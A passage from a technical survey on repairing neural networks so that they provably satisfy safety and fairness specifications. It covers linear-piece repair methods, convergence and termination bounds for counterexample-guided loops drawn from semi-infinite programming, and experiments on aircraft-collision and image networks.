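For a given input, whether a hidden neuron is on depends only on the weights up to its own layer. A repair that changes only the output layer therefore leaves every linear piece where it was, so the argument from finitely many pieces is valid in this case. The loop stops if it has an optimal verifier and keeps its counterexamples, because each piece has finitely many corners, edges and other faces. In the V-shaped network, a loop that can change only c stops after one counterexample.

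*REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used this fact to repair networks for global robustness, which limits how much the output may differ between any two inputs that are close together. A violation requires a steep slope somewhere between the two inputs, so the method searches for pieces on which the network is too steep. It then computes the smallest change to the last layer that repairs all the pieces found so far. This change can make other pieces too steep, so the method searches again. Fu and colleagues proved that the process ends, because the number of pieces is finite and every round has a solution. Setting all the last layer's weights to zero is always one solution, although the network then gives the same output for every input.

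Searching for steep pieces takes a lot of computation, and their experiments replaced it with random sampling, which loses the guarantee. In one test, they repaired 30 sampled areas of a network that predicts credit risk, under the rule that changing age alone should change the output by at most 0.01. The share of sampled pairs that broke the rule fell from 75.5% to 0.0%, and accuracy fell from 76.6% to 75.6%. But the largest difference they could still find was 0.028, nearly three times the limit.

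### One linear program instead of a loop

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to change any one layer without moving the pieces. They start from a small network that, for inputs from 0 to 2, computes

y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

The output falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at −1. If the weight on x in the second neuron changes from 1 to 2, the neuron computes ReLU(2x − 1). This changes the slope and moves the boundary between the pieces from x = 1 to x = 0.5. Moving the boundary makes repair hard, because the slope of the output at a fixed input can change abruptly when a boundary passes over that input.

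Their solution is a decoupled network, which has two copies of every weight. The first copy determines only which neurons are on. The second computes the output, but takes its on/off pattern from the first. Repair changes one layer of the second copy. The pieces then stay in place, and the output at any fixed input is a linear function of the changes. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Copy the weights to build a decoupled network that computes the same function as the original.
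2. Cut each polytope in the specification along the boundaries between pieces, and list the corners of the resulting parts.
3. At each corner, write the output as a linear function of the changes to the chosen layer, and turn the rule into linear constraints on these changes.
4. Solve a linear program for the smallest changes that satisfy all the constraints.

Suppose the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The corners are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and 1 counts twice because it belongs to two pieces. Let d be the change to the weight on x in the first neuron. At x = 0.5 the output is −0.5(1 + d), which requires d ≥ −0.2. At x = 1, approached from the left, it is −(1 + d), which requires d ≤ −0.2. So d must be −0.2. The output at x = 1.5 is then −0.7, which is within the allowed range, and no other weight needs to change.

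If the linear program has a solution, the repaired network satisfies the rule at every point of the given polytopes, and no smaller change to that layer of the decoupled network would achieve this. If the program has no solution, no change to that layer can make the network satisfy the rule. The method needs no counterexample loop because the program already contains every constraint that a loop could add.

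The running time is polynomial in the number of corners, but that number can be enormous. Sotoudeh and Thakur expect on the order of mⁿ pieces for a network with m neurons and an input set of n dimensions. The ACAS Xu network has five inputs, but the tools available at the time could compute the pieces of a network that large only on lines and planes. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore repaired the network on ten flat slices through the input set of one safety rule. This took 21 seconds for more than 150,000 corners, and only the last layer could be repaired.

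The rule also allowed either of two advisories, a choice that a linear program cannot express, so the repair required whichever of the two the original network had rated higher at each corner. The repaired network was correct on all ten repaired slices, but 290 of 5,466 counterexamples from other slices remained, so it still broke the full rule.

Decoupling can also make the output jump. If repair raises the second neuron's weight on x from 1 to 2 in the second copy only, the neuron still switches on at x = 1, but it now contributes 2 − 1 = 1 there, so the output jumps from −1 to 0.

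### Patching pieces and straightening them

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) avoids such jumps by adding small patch networks and leaving the original weights unchanged. Its tool, REASSURE, finds the piece that contains a counterexample and uses a linear program to compute the smallest linear correction that makes the network satisfy the rule on the whole piece. It then adds a patch that equals this correction on the piece and falls steeply to zero outside it.

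The paper's example is the network ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, whose output must lie between 0 and 2. The output leaves this range only on the piece where both neurons are on, where it equals 3x₁ + x₂ − 1 and reaches 3 at (1, 1). Adding (1 − 5x₁)/4 on this piece repairs the network, and no correction with a smaller maximum absolute value would. The paper prints a different correction, −(x₁ + x₂)/2, which also lowers the output at (1, 1) to 2 but lowers it to −0.3 at (0.2, 0.4), outside the allowed range.

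Fu and Li proved that a sufficiently steep patch does not break correct neighboring pieces and that a new patch does not undo an old one. A loop that patches the piece around each counterexample therefore stops after at most one patch per faulty piece. For instance, the V-shaped network with t = 0.5 and c = −1 needs two patches.

REASSURE's repairs make the network larger. On a simplified aircraft network with three inputs, REASSURE repaired 87 faulty pieces in about 2.5 seconds, and accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 97.8%. Each patch added 66 parameters on average, so the repair added about 5,700 parameters to a network that had around 3,000. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) also reports that REASSURE made a robot controller perform much worse inside the patched pieces.

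Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately move the linear pieces without adding parameters. In one example, the network has a kink at x = 2, and its output must lie between 0 and 0.4 for x from 1.5 to 3. Repairing only the endpoints gives outputs of 0.35 and 0.4 there, but 0.532 at x = 2. Their tool, APRNN, first changes the hidden layer so that the kink moves to x = 3. The network is then linear on the whole interval, so a second linear program only has to repair the endpoints.

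In general, APRNN requires every neuron to be in the same state at all corners of a given polytope, which places the whole polytope inside one linear piece. It can change several layers, and its running time is polynomial in the network's size and the number of corners. But a network can satisfy the specification without being linear on the polytope, so APRNN can report failure even when suitable weights exist. A polytope can also have too many corners to list, as a box of images does.

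### Bounds in place of corners

Some newer methods replace the list of corners with bounds on what the neurons can output. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents PROF, a method for repairing classifiers that treat two people differently when they differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender or age. PROF starts from a list of inputs and considers the set of all people similar to each one. It first trains the hidden layers to narrow the range of values each neuron can take over such a set. It then computes new weights for the last layer with a mixed-integer linear program, whose constraints ensure that everyone in the set gets the same decision.

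Bounds are quick to compute because they treat neurons separately, but this also makes them loose. In one of the paper's examples, simple interval bounds give a minimum output of −1.8, which would require two hidden neurons to reach 14 at the same time. No input does this, and the true minimum is −0.6. Repair based on such bounds has to correct violations that cannot occur, so it may change the network more than necessary. PROF reduces this problem by using tighter bounds that account for how neurons depend on the same inputs.

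PROF's guarantee covers only the sets around the listed inputs. Over the entire input space, PROF removed 93% of the unfairness on average (the best earlier method removed 73%), so a loop that checked the whole space would still find counterexamples.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025) also works with hidden values. It computes a box to represent the set of hidden values that lead to allowed outputs, and uses the distance to this box in the repair. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) extends provable repair to a much larger kind of image-recognition network without changing its architecture. The guarantee covers only a finite list of images, so it needs no argument about linear pieces.

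### Counting the possible weights

Counting candidates, as in program synthesis, bounds the number of iterations for any network, whether or not its linear pieces move. A computer stores each weight in finitely many bits, so a given network shape allows only finitely many networks. A loop that enforces all its stored counterexamples exactly must therefore stop eventually, either with a correct network or because no candidates remain.

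The bound is too large to be useful in practice. The ACAS Xu network that Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired has 13,350 parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, there are 2⁴²⁷²⁰⁰ possible combinations of values, or about 10¹²⁸⁶⁰⁰.

The loop can take a long time even on the V-shaped network. If t and c must be multiples of 2⁻²⁰, the loop stops, but only after 1,048,577 counterexamples, when it has stored every possible position of the kink.

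The argument also requires the verifier and the retraining step to use the same arithmetic. If the verifier uses exact real arithmetic while retraining checks rounded outputs, the verifier may report a violation so small that it disappears when the outputs are rounded. Retraining can then return the same weights, and the loop makes no further progress.

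## Bounded weights and a safety margin: what semi-infinite programming guarantees

Two guarantees from semi-infinite programming hold for the repair loop even when retraining moves the linear pieces. If the weights are bounded and the verifier is optimal, the loop either stops or gets arbitrarily close to the best repair. If the retrained network also satisfies the specification by a fixed margin on every stored counterexample, the loop stops after finitely many rounds.

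### The exchange method of Blankenship and Falk

J. W. Blankenship and J. E. Falk published the standard form of the exchange method in 1976. Turan, Jäschke and Kannan (2023), in *Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs*, set out its steps, which match those of the repair loop:

| Exchange method | Repair loop |
|---|---|
| Start with an empty list of constraints and a tolerance of zero or more | Start with no stored counterexamples |
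| Find the global minimum of the objective under the listed constraints | Retrain: minimize J while satisfying the specification on the stored counterexamples |
| Record this minimum as a lower bound | J for the current weights is at most J for the best repair |
| Find the constraint that the current solution violates most | Run an optimal verifier |
| Stop if the violation is within the tolerance | Stop if no counterexample remains, or only small violations |
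| Otherwise add the constraint and repeat | Otherwise store the counterexample and retrain |

The convergence theorem assumes that the set of allowed weights and the set of inputs are both compact (closed and bounded). It also assumes that J and the constraint function g(θ, x) = f_Sat(net_θ(x)) are continuous, that at least one solution exists, and that both minimizations find global minima. Under these assumptions, the lower bounds converge to the value of J at the best repair. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (Mogalle, Seufert et al., 2022) gives a version of the theorem for the weights themselves. Either the method stops with an optimal solution, or every accumulation point of its candidates is optimal. An accumulation point is a point with infinitely many candidates within any distance of it, however small.

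*An adaptive discretization method solving semi-infinite optimization problems* (Seidel and Küfer, 2019) gives a short proof that the limit of the weights satisfies every constraint. Compactness lets us choose a subsequence in which the weights θ₁, θ₂, … converge to θ* and the counterexamples x₁, x₂, … converge to x*. All weights after round k are correct on xₖ, so in the limit θ* is correct on x*. Each xₖ was the worst input for θₖ, so x* is a worst input for θ*, and θ* is therefore correct on every input. J(θ*) is also no higher than the best repair's J, because no earlier candidate had a higher J than the best repair.

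The early-exit example shows why the proof needs worst inputs. In that example, both the weight and the counterexamples approached 1/2, and the limit was correct at 1/2, but the worst input was 1. The proof also needs bounded weights. In the runaway example, the weights grew without bound, so they had no accumulation point.

The theorem does not promise that the loop ever stops. As Turan and colleagues point out, the method may not produce a single solution that satisfies all the constraints in finite time. Seidel and Küfer give an example with two weights between −1 and 1:

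minimize −θ₁ + 1.5θ₂ subject to x² − 2θ₁x + θ₂ ≥ 0 for every x in [−1, 1].

The worst input is always x = θ₁, where the left-hand side equals θ₂ − θ₁². The constraints are therefore equivalent to θ₂ ≥ θ₁², and the best solution is θ₁ = 1/3, θ₂ = 1/9. In the exchange method, θ₁ takes the values 1, 0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and so on. From the third value onwards, each is the midpoint of two earlier ones, so its denominator is a power of two and it never equals 1/3. The distance to the solution roughly halves in each round.

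This run has bounded inputs, bounded weights, an optimal verifier and exact retraining, and every constraint is linear in the weights. The model is a quadratic curve rather than a neural network, but the example rules out any termination proof that relies only on compactness, continuity and convexity. Adding a tolerance of one millionth ends the run after eleven counterexamples, because the violation falls to a quarter of its size in each round.

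### Counting candidates by the distance between them

With a tolerance, we can bound the number of rounds in advance. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, do this by showing that the candidates cannot lie close together. The argument uses three numbers besides the number of weights, n:

- R is the radius of a ball that contains all the candidate weights.
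- V is the tolerance, so the loop continues only while some violation exceeds V.
- G is a Lipschitz constant: moving the weights by a distance d changes g(θ, x) by at most Gd, whatever the input x.

Suppose the verifier finds that θₖ violates the specification at xₖ by more than V. Any later candidate θⱼ satisfies the stored constraint at xₖ, so the value of g at xₖ is below −V for θₖ and at least zero for θⱼ. Since g changes by at most G per unit of distance, θₖ and θⱼ are more than V/G apart. This holds for every pair of rejected candidates.

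Now draw a ball of radius V/(2G) around each rejected candidate. No two of these balls overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius R + V/(2G). The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so K rejected candidates satisfy

K · (V/(2G))ⁿ ≤ (R + V/(2G))ⁿ, and therefore K ≤ (2RG/V + 1)ⁿ.

Mutapcic and Boyd's published bound is (RG/V + 1)ⁿ, which omits the factor of 2. They draw balls of diameter V/G but use V/G as the radius when they compute the volumes. In one dimension, for example, the points −1, 0 and 1 lie in a ball of radius 1 and are more than 0.9 apart. With V/G = 0.9, the published formula gives a limit of 2.1 points, while the corrected one gives 3.2. The error does not change the conclusion that the loop stops.

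The count does not depend on the convexity of the constraints, which Mutapcic and Boyd assume only to make the retraining step efficient to solve. The argument therefore covers ReLU networks, which have a finite G whenever the weights and inputs are bounded. However, G can be very large because a change in an early layer passes through the weights of all later layers.

The argument also works for counterexamples that are not the worst, as long as each violation exceeds V. But the stopping test must still check the worst violation, or the loop can accept a bad network, as in the early-exit example.

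The bound also limits how a loop without a tolerance can fail. For any positive V, only finitely many rounds can have a violation above V. So if the weights are bounded, the verifier is optimal and the run never stops, its worst violations must shrink towards zero, and it cannot cycle or stall at a fixed level of error.

### Adding a margin

A tolerance makes the loop stop, but the final network may still break the rule by up to V. To end with a correct network, we can instead require retraining to satisfy g(θ, xᵢ) ≥ δ on every stored counterexample, where δ is a positive margin, and stop the loop only when the verifier proves that g is at least zero everywhere.

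The same derivation applies. When the verifier returns xₖ, the value of g there is below zero. For all later candidates it is at least δ, so the candidates lie more than δ/G apart and the verifier can return at most

(2RG/δ + 1)ⁿ

counterexamples. The size of the violation no longer matters, so any real counterexample will do, including one from an early-exit verifier.

In the early-exit example, θ has to reach 1. With a margin of 0.1, each retraining raises θ by more than 0.1, so the loop stops after at most ten retrainings.

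With a margin of δ, repair also stops in the moving-kink example, where the output is |x − t| + c. Retraining must keep c at least δ minus the distance from the kink to the nearest stored input, so c cannot be negative once every possible kink position is within δ of a stored input.

| Margin δ | Counterexamples before the loop stops | J of the final network (best repair: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.0375 |
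| 0.01 | 65 | 1.0022 |
| 0.001 | 513 | 1.00002 |

The final network is correct but no longer optimal. Its J lies between the J of the best repair and the J of the best repair that satisfies the rule by a margin of δ on every input. The latter is 1 + δ in this example. A smaller margin gives a better repair but takes more rounds.

Optimization researchers use margins in this way to get usable solutions from the exchange method. In 2011, Alexander Mitsos published an algorithm based on what he called restriction of the right-hand side. It keeps two lists of constraints. The first is used as in the ordinary exchange method and gives lower bounds on the best objective value. The second requires a margin, so its candidates can pass the verifier, and each one that passes gives an upper bound. The algorithm then divides the margin by a fixed factor. It also reduces the margin if it is too large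 for any candidate to satisfy the second list. The algorithm stops when the two bounds are close enough. Mitsos proved that this happens after finitely many steps if some nearly optimal solution satisfies all the constraints strictly.

### What the margin argument assumes

The first assumption is that a solution with margin exists, meaning that some allowed weights satisfy g ≥ δ on every input. Some specifications have solutions, but none with margin. For example, if the output must equal exactly 1, the satisfaction function −|y − 1| is never positive, so no margin is possible. If no solution with margin exists, the retraining step may eventually have no weights to return.

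The second assumption is that retraining always finds weights that satisfy every stored constraint by the margin. These weights don't have to minimize J, but they are still hard to find for a large network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) explains why using complexity theory. When the weights are unknown, each layer multiplies them by unknown activations, so the constraints become polynomial rather than linear. Training a ReLU network is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* (2024) deals with this by replacing each constraint with a linear approximation around the current weights. The largest network in that work has about 180,000 parameters, and its authors knew of no practical method that guarantees a solution to the original constraints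 at such sizes.

The weights must also stay within a ball of known radius. Imposing a limit on them during retraining ensures this directly. If J is the distance from the original weights and retraining minimizes it exactly, no separate limit is needed. No candidate can then be further from the original weights than the nearest solution with margin, so the distance to that solution can serve as R.

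### How large the bound is

The number of weights is the exponent in the packing bound, so the bound is enormous for real networks. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, for a total of 13,305 weights and biases. Sotoudeh and Thakur reported a slightly higher count of 13,350. If 2RG/V is only 20, the bound for 13,305 parameters is 21¹³³⁰⁵, or about 10¹⁷⁵⁹² rounds.

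Mutapcic and Boyd's examples took between six and about twenty rounds. In one, they chose the signal weights for 40 antennas with slightly uncertain positions, to suppress signals from unwanted directions. The method found a very good design in ten rounds and reached a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ in 20. In another, they chose 50 successive forces to move two masses on springs to a target position, although the masses, springs and damping were uncertain. Six rounds reduced the worst deviation they could find from 0.68 to 0.15.

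These problems show how pessimistic the count is. The count is based on each counterexample excluding only a tiny ball of weights, but a constraint that is linear in the weights excludes everything on one side of a plane, which is usually far more. Because these problems are convex, we can infer little from them about the number of rounds for a neural network.

Counting the counterexamples instead of the candidates gives a smaller bound when the input has few dimensions. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of g with respect to x, so that moving x by a distance d changes g by at most Ld for any candidate weights. If g is at least δ at a stored input, it cannot be negative within a distance of δ/L. Each new counterexample must therefore lie more than δ/L from all stored ones. If the inputs have dimension m and lie in a ball of radius r, the verifier can return at most (2rL/δ + 1)ᵐ counterexamples.

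The moving-kink example has two weights, so counting candidates gives a bound of 441 for δ = 0.1. It has one input, so counting counterexamples gives a bound of 11, close to the actual nine. For a network with five inputs, like ACAS Xu, the counterexample bound is about four million when the ratio 2rL/δ is 20, and about 10¹⁵ when the ratio is 1,000. For an image with 784 pixels, the bound is about 10¹⁰³⁶ even at a ratio of 20, which is too large to be useful.

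Robotics researchers use the same fact about neighborhoods to avoid violations altogether. *Provably Feasible Semi-Infinite Program Under Collision Constraints via Subdivision* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for planning robot movements that keep a safe distance from obstacles at every moment. If the robot is far enough beyond the safe distance at the middle of a time interval, it cannot come too close at any time in that interval. Requiring this extra distance on fixed intervals often leaves no possible movement, so the method splits an interval only where the check fails. The paper proves that the method stops after finitely many iterations near a local optimum, and that every intermediate movement is free of collisions. However, the method has to start from a safe movement, whereas a repair loop starts from a faulty network.

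### Slow convergence and faster variants

Even the most-violating counterexample can be a poor choice. Turan and colleagues illustrate this with a test problem from Mitsos, which has one weight θ between 0 and 6 and inputs x between 2 and 6:

minimize 10 − θ subject to x²/(1 + e^(−40(θ − x))) + θ − x − 2 ≤ 0 for every x.

The fraction is close to zero when θ is well below x and close to x² when θ is well above x. In effect, the constraint for each input x excludes weights larger than about x, so the solution is θ = 2, with an objective value of 8.

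At θ = 6, the largest violation is about 32, at an input just below 6. Adding that input lowers θ only to 5.81. The next worst input is again just below θ, and adding it lowers θ to 5.62. The lower bound on the objective starts at 4 and reaches 5.62 in the tenth iteration, 7.12 in the twentieth and 8 in the 28th. Adding the input x = 2 would have given θ = 2 immediately, but the method does not select it because its violation at θ = 6 is only 6.

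Turan and colleagues therefore choose the input that would raise the lower bound the most. On the test problem, their method needs only that one input. Finding the best input can be as hard as solving the original problem, but a locally best input also gives a valid constraint, and in their experiments it almost always sped up convergence.

Seidel and Küfer speed up the method in another way. The ordinary exchange method enforces the rule at the old worst input, although the worst input moves when the weights change. Their version also computes how fast the worst input moves and adds a constraint at its predicted position. Close to the solution, the error in each round is at most a constant times the square of the previous error. On a slightly modified version of their example, their method reaches an accuracy of 10⁻⁶ in four iterations, while the ordinary method takes about 20. The proof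 assumes that the functions are three times differentiable and that each constraint has a unique worst input at the solution. ReLU networks are not differentiable at the boundaries between their linear pieces, so the result does not cover them.

Mutapcic and Boyd describe several variants that make each round cheaper or reduce the number of rounds. They tested them on a linear problem with 50 variables and 100 uncertain constraints:

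- **Dropping constraints.** Keeping only the 250 most violated constraints limited the size of each optimization problem. Convergence became slower and more erratic, but the method still reached the solution.
- **Regularization.** Adding a penalty for moving far from the previous solution made convergence much faster.
- **Barrier terms.** A term that grows without limit near the edge of each constraint keeps solutions away from that edge. This also made convergence fast.
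- **Warm starts.** Starting each optimization from the previous solution reduced the total work over 20 rounds of the barrier method from 622 steps to 124. Solving the problem without any uncertainty took 32.

Their convergence proof does not cover dropped constraints, though they note that others have extended such proofs to allow them. The loop that cycled in the section on linear models had discarded the constraint that kept J from falling. In a convex problem, discarding a constraint that has slack at the current minimum does not lower J, but in a nonconvex problem it can make a better solution feasible elsewhere and bring back an old fault.

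Regularization does not change the packing bound, because every candidate still satisfies all the stored constraints. However, the loop then returns weights that minimize J plus the penalty rather than J alone.

Real computations also contain small errors, which the original theorem does not allow. *One-Dimensional Nonnegative Spline Smoothing via Convex Semi-Infinite Programming with a Cutting-Plane Method* (2026) proves convergence, with a rate, for a version that tolerates slight errors in the subproblems, but the proof requires a convex problem.

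### The open case since 2023

Boetius and colleagues left open whether the loop always stops when the inputs are bounded, all the weights are free, the verifier is optimal and there is no tolerance or margin. Later papers on repair treat termination as unproved. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* guarantees a safe controller only if the loop stops. Kresse and colleagues built two loops that fine-tune and re-verify a cruise controller, for comparison with their own method. Both loops ended with a certified controller, although no theorem guaranteed this.

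Recent work in optimization comes closer to neural networks but proves convergence rather than termination. *Exact penalty methods with adaptive discretization for nonsmooth semi-infinite optimization* (2026) allows functions with kinks, such as ReLU networks. Its method converges to stationary points, where no small change gives a first-order improvement, if the penalty stays bounded or the constraints are well behaved at the limit. Melcher, Alizadeh and Heitt (2025), in *Semi-infinite Nonconvex Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, bound the number of iterations needed to come within ε of a stationary point that satisfies the constraints. They assume that the violation does not flatten out too much as it approaches zero. In a typical case the bound grows as 1/ε³, so making ε ten times smaller makes the bound a thousand times larger, and there is no bound for ε = 0.

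If J can be any continuous function of the weights, however, a small change to the moving-kink example answers the question: the loop can run forever. The original example had to restrict the weights, but J can do the same job with a penalty. Take the ordinary ReLU network

y = a₁ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + a₂ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + c, with x in [0, 1] and the rule y ≥ 0,

and let retraining change all seven weights. Let P be the smallest total change to the first six weights that turns the network into the V-shaped one, |x − t| + c, for some t between 0 and 1. The objective is J = |c + 1| + 3P.

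Retraining never gains by making P positive:

1. The V-shaped network with c = 0 is always allowed and has J = 1. The best weights therefore have J ≤ 1, so P is at most 1/3.
2. With P this small, changing the first six weights back to the nearest V shape alters the output by at most 2P at any input.
3. Raising c by 2P makes up for this, so all the stored constraints still hold.
4. The two changes together add at most 2P to J and remove 3P. If P was positive, J falls, so the original weights were not the best.

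Exact retraining therefore always returns a V-shaped network, and the loop runs forever, as in the original example. So a general termination proof must assume something about J. The example does not show whether the loop terminates with objectives used in practice, such as the training loss. With a margin of 0.1, this loop also stops after nine counterexamples.

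## Aircraft-control and image networks: how repair loops behave in experiments

On trained networks, the repair loop usually stops, although no theorem guarantees that it will. Boetius and colleagues ran it on 234 repair problems, using an early-exit verifier and SpecRepair for the retraining step. In 220 runs, the final network satisfied its specification. The other 14 runs failed, but the number of rounds was never unusually high.

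### Retraining with penalties

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, replaced the hard constraints of the repair problem with penalties, so that ordinary gradient training can handle them. The tool works in four steps:

1. A global optimization algorithm searches the input set for the lowest value of the satisfaction function. This search is a falsifier, so it can miss counterexamples.
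2. Retraining minimizes the original training loss L plus a penalty for each counterexample xᵢ: L(θ) + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −f_Sat(net_θ(xᵢ))).
3. Each multiplier μᵢ starts at 1. If the network is still wrong on xᵢ after training, the tool doubles μᵢ and trains again.
4. When the search finds no more counterexamples, a verifier called ERAN checks the network. If ERAN finds one, the tool returns to step 2.

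In the small network at the start, a penalty multiplier below 1 left the fault in place and one above 1 removed it. Nobody knows this threshold in advance for a large network, but repeatedly doubling the multiplier soon passes it. After ten doublings, a violation of 0.01 adds about 10 to the loss. But if no weights can correct all the counterexamples, step 3 keeps doubling the multiplier until time runs out.

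Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared three optimization algorithms for the search. They chose the one that found the largest violations, although another was faster, because large violations led to more successful repairs. They then tested the tool on ACAS Xu networks and on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for small color photographs (CIFAR-10). The classifiers had to keep the same label for a given image when every pixel changed by at most 0.03.

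| Networks | Problems | Repaired | Failed | Verifier answered "unknown" | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 36 | 28 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| MNIST | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 88 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

On ACAS Xu, verification took a median of 265 seconds and retraining took 13 seconds, while on MNIST verification took less than a second and retraining took 161 seconds.

The repaired ACAS Xu networks gave the same advice as the originals on a median of 99.5% of test inputs. One network matched its original on only 14.5%, although its scores had moved by just 0.15 on average. ACAS Xu advises the action with the lowest score, so a small shift can change the advice when the two lowest scores are close. This repair still counts as a success because the network satisfied its specification.

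SpecRepair stops after a fixed number of rounds, so these results cannot show how the loop would behave without a limit. Boetius and colleagues removed the limit in their own experiments.

### Optimal against early-exit verifiers

Boetius and colleagues had proved that an early-exit verifier can keep the loop running forever. To test whether this matters in practice, they modified ERAN so that it could act as either kind of verifier. They kept everything else the same, including the margin of 10⁻⁴ that retraining had to achieve on stored counterexamples. Each run had a time limit of three hours for ACAS Xu and MNIST, and one hour for the smaller networks.

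The 34 ACAS Xu networks all broke the rule that "clear of conflict" must not be the least-advised action when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Each of the 50 MNIST problems required one network to be robust around 25 images. Another 100 problems concerned a network with 20 hidden neurons that predicts whether two particles will collide, and some of its inputs satisfied the rule from the start. The last 50 came from learned database indexes, where a small network predicts which block of data contains a key and may be off by at most one block.

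The authors' conference slides give the exact percentages. Each cell of the table lists the percentage of problems on which the optimal verifier did better, then the percentage on which the early-exit verifier did better, then the percentage of ties. Running times within 30 seconds of each other count as ties. Where the numbers add up to less than 100, both verifiers failed on the remaining problems.

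| Networks | Fewer rounds (%) | Less time (%) | Repaired, optimal | Repaired, early-exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 79 / 18 / 3 | 0 / 97 / 3 | 28 of 34 | 34 of 34 |
| MNIST | 56 / 20 / 24 | 6 / 86 / 8 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Collision detection | 56 / 28 / 9 | 9 / 10 / 74 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Database index | 0 / 0 / 92 | 0 / 0 / 92 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The optimal verifier usually saved rounds, and its advantage on ACAS Xu was larger than the percentages indicate. The percentages count six of the 34 networks as wins for the early-exit verifier, but the optimal verifier ran out of time on all six. On the 28 networks that both repaired, the optimal verifier needed fewer rounds on 27 and the same number on one.

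The optimal verifier still took longer overall than the early-exit verifier, because it had to search the whole input set in every round. The choice of verifier made almost no difference to accuracy. On MNIST, for example, the median accuracy after repair was 97.4% with the optimal verifier and 97.5% with the early-exit one.

All eight additional failures of the optimal verifier, six on ACAS Xu and two on MNIST, were timeouts. On the two sets of smaller networks, success also depended on which counterexamples the search found. Retraining could sometimes correct the counterexamples from one search method but not those from another.

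### Starting with a falsifier

A falsifier can do most of the searching for counterexamples if a verifier takes over once the falsifier finds no more. Boetius and colleagues tried this with BIM, which follows the gradient of the satisfaction function downhill from ten random starting points. On MNIST, BIM was about ten times faster than the early-exit verifier and sometimes found larger violations. Repair that started with BIM was fastest on 70% of the MNIST problems, compared with 26% for repair that used only the early-exit verifier.

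The verifier often found more counterexamples at this stage, and the loop needed several further rounds. Ideally, the verifier would have run only once, to prove that none remained.

BIM generally found no counterexamples on ACAS Xu, even though all 34 networks had them. SpecRepair's global search found them about ten times faster than the verifier, but the total time fell by less than that speedup would suggest, because some runs needed more repair rounds and others took longer in the final verification. On MNIST the global search did not help, since its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

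### Computing the new weights with a solver

Goldberger and colleagues turned retraining into a verification problem. For a fixed counterexample, the values entering a given layer are constant, so the changes to that layer's weights can serve as the inputs of a new network. A verifier can then search for changes within a size limit that correct the output, and a binary search over that limit finds the smallest change.

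In their small network, the retraining step affects how many counterexamples the loop needs. At (3, 4), the hidden values are 0 and 2. If repair may change the output weights and minimizes the largest change to any of them, it sets both weights on the second hidden neuron to zero. Both outputs are then zero on the whole square, which satisfies y₁ ≥ y₂, so the loop stops after one counterexample. When repair could change only a bias, the loop needed two counterexamples.

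The method becomes computationally demanding because every stored counterexample adds another copy of the network to the problem. In the ACAS Xu run that Goldberger and colleagues stopped after several days, the first two repairs each changed a single weight and the third changed two, all by about 0.003 or less. The counterexamples lay far apart, which suggested to them that the fault was not minor. When Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tried the method on 35 ACAS Xu problems, it reached the three-hour limit on all of them. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) also computes weights with a logic solver and handles networks with up to a few hundred parameters, while an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000.

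Small weight changes can also reduce accuracy. In another experiment, Goldberger and colleagues used the same method to change the labels that a digit classifier gave to chosen images, again minimizing the largest change to any output weight. The classifier's accuracy fell from 97% to an average of 87% after they changed one label, 59% after five and 9% after 25.

### Training a new network in every round

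In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2024), Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin restart training from random weights in every round and carry over only the training data. In 2020, Aishwarya Sivaraman and colleagues had used counterexamples to train monotonic networks, whose output must never fall when a chosen input rises. Zavatteri and colleagues allow any rule built from linear inequalities and logical connectives.

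Their networks score how appropriate eight household tasks are for a robot, given 28 facts about the room. One rule requires mopping to get the lowest score whenever a child is within 60 centimeters. The other requires that mopping close to a person never score higher than mopping close to an animal.

In each round, a solver finds up to 50 counterexamples. For each one, the method computes the nearest allowed output and adds the corrected example, along with up to 20 similar ones, to the training data. It then trains a new network. Training does not guarantee that the new network is correct on the stored examples, so the termination proofs for loops that enforce their constraints do not apply.

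The 30 runs combined five network shapes, three learning rates and two rules, and all ended with a certified network. Runs with the rule about children took 16 to 65 rounds. Runs with the rule about people and animals took at most 11 rounds in 12 of 15 cases, but 62, 97 and 136 in the other three. The longest run took over 14 hours and added 118,480 examples to a training set of 8,840. Its final network had a test error of 0.161, compared with 0.060 before certification.

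Learning rates do not explain the slow runs. The lowest rate gave the slowest run for one network shape, but for another shape the lowest rate took only eight rounds while the middle rate took 97. Each setting was run only once, so the random starting weights may be responsible.

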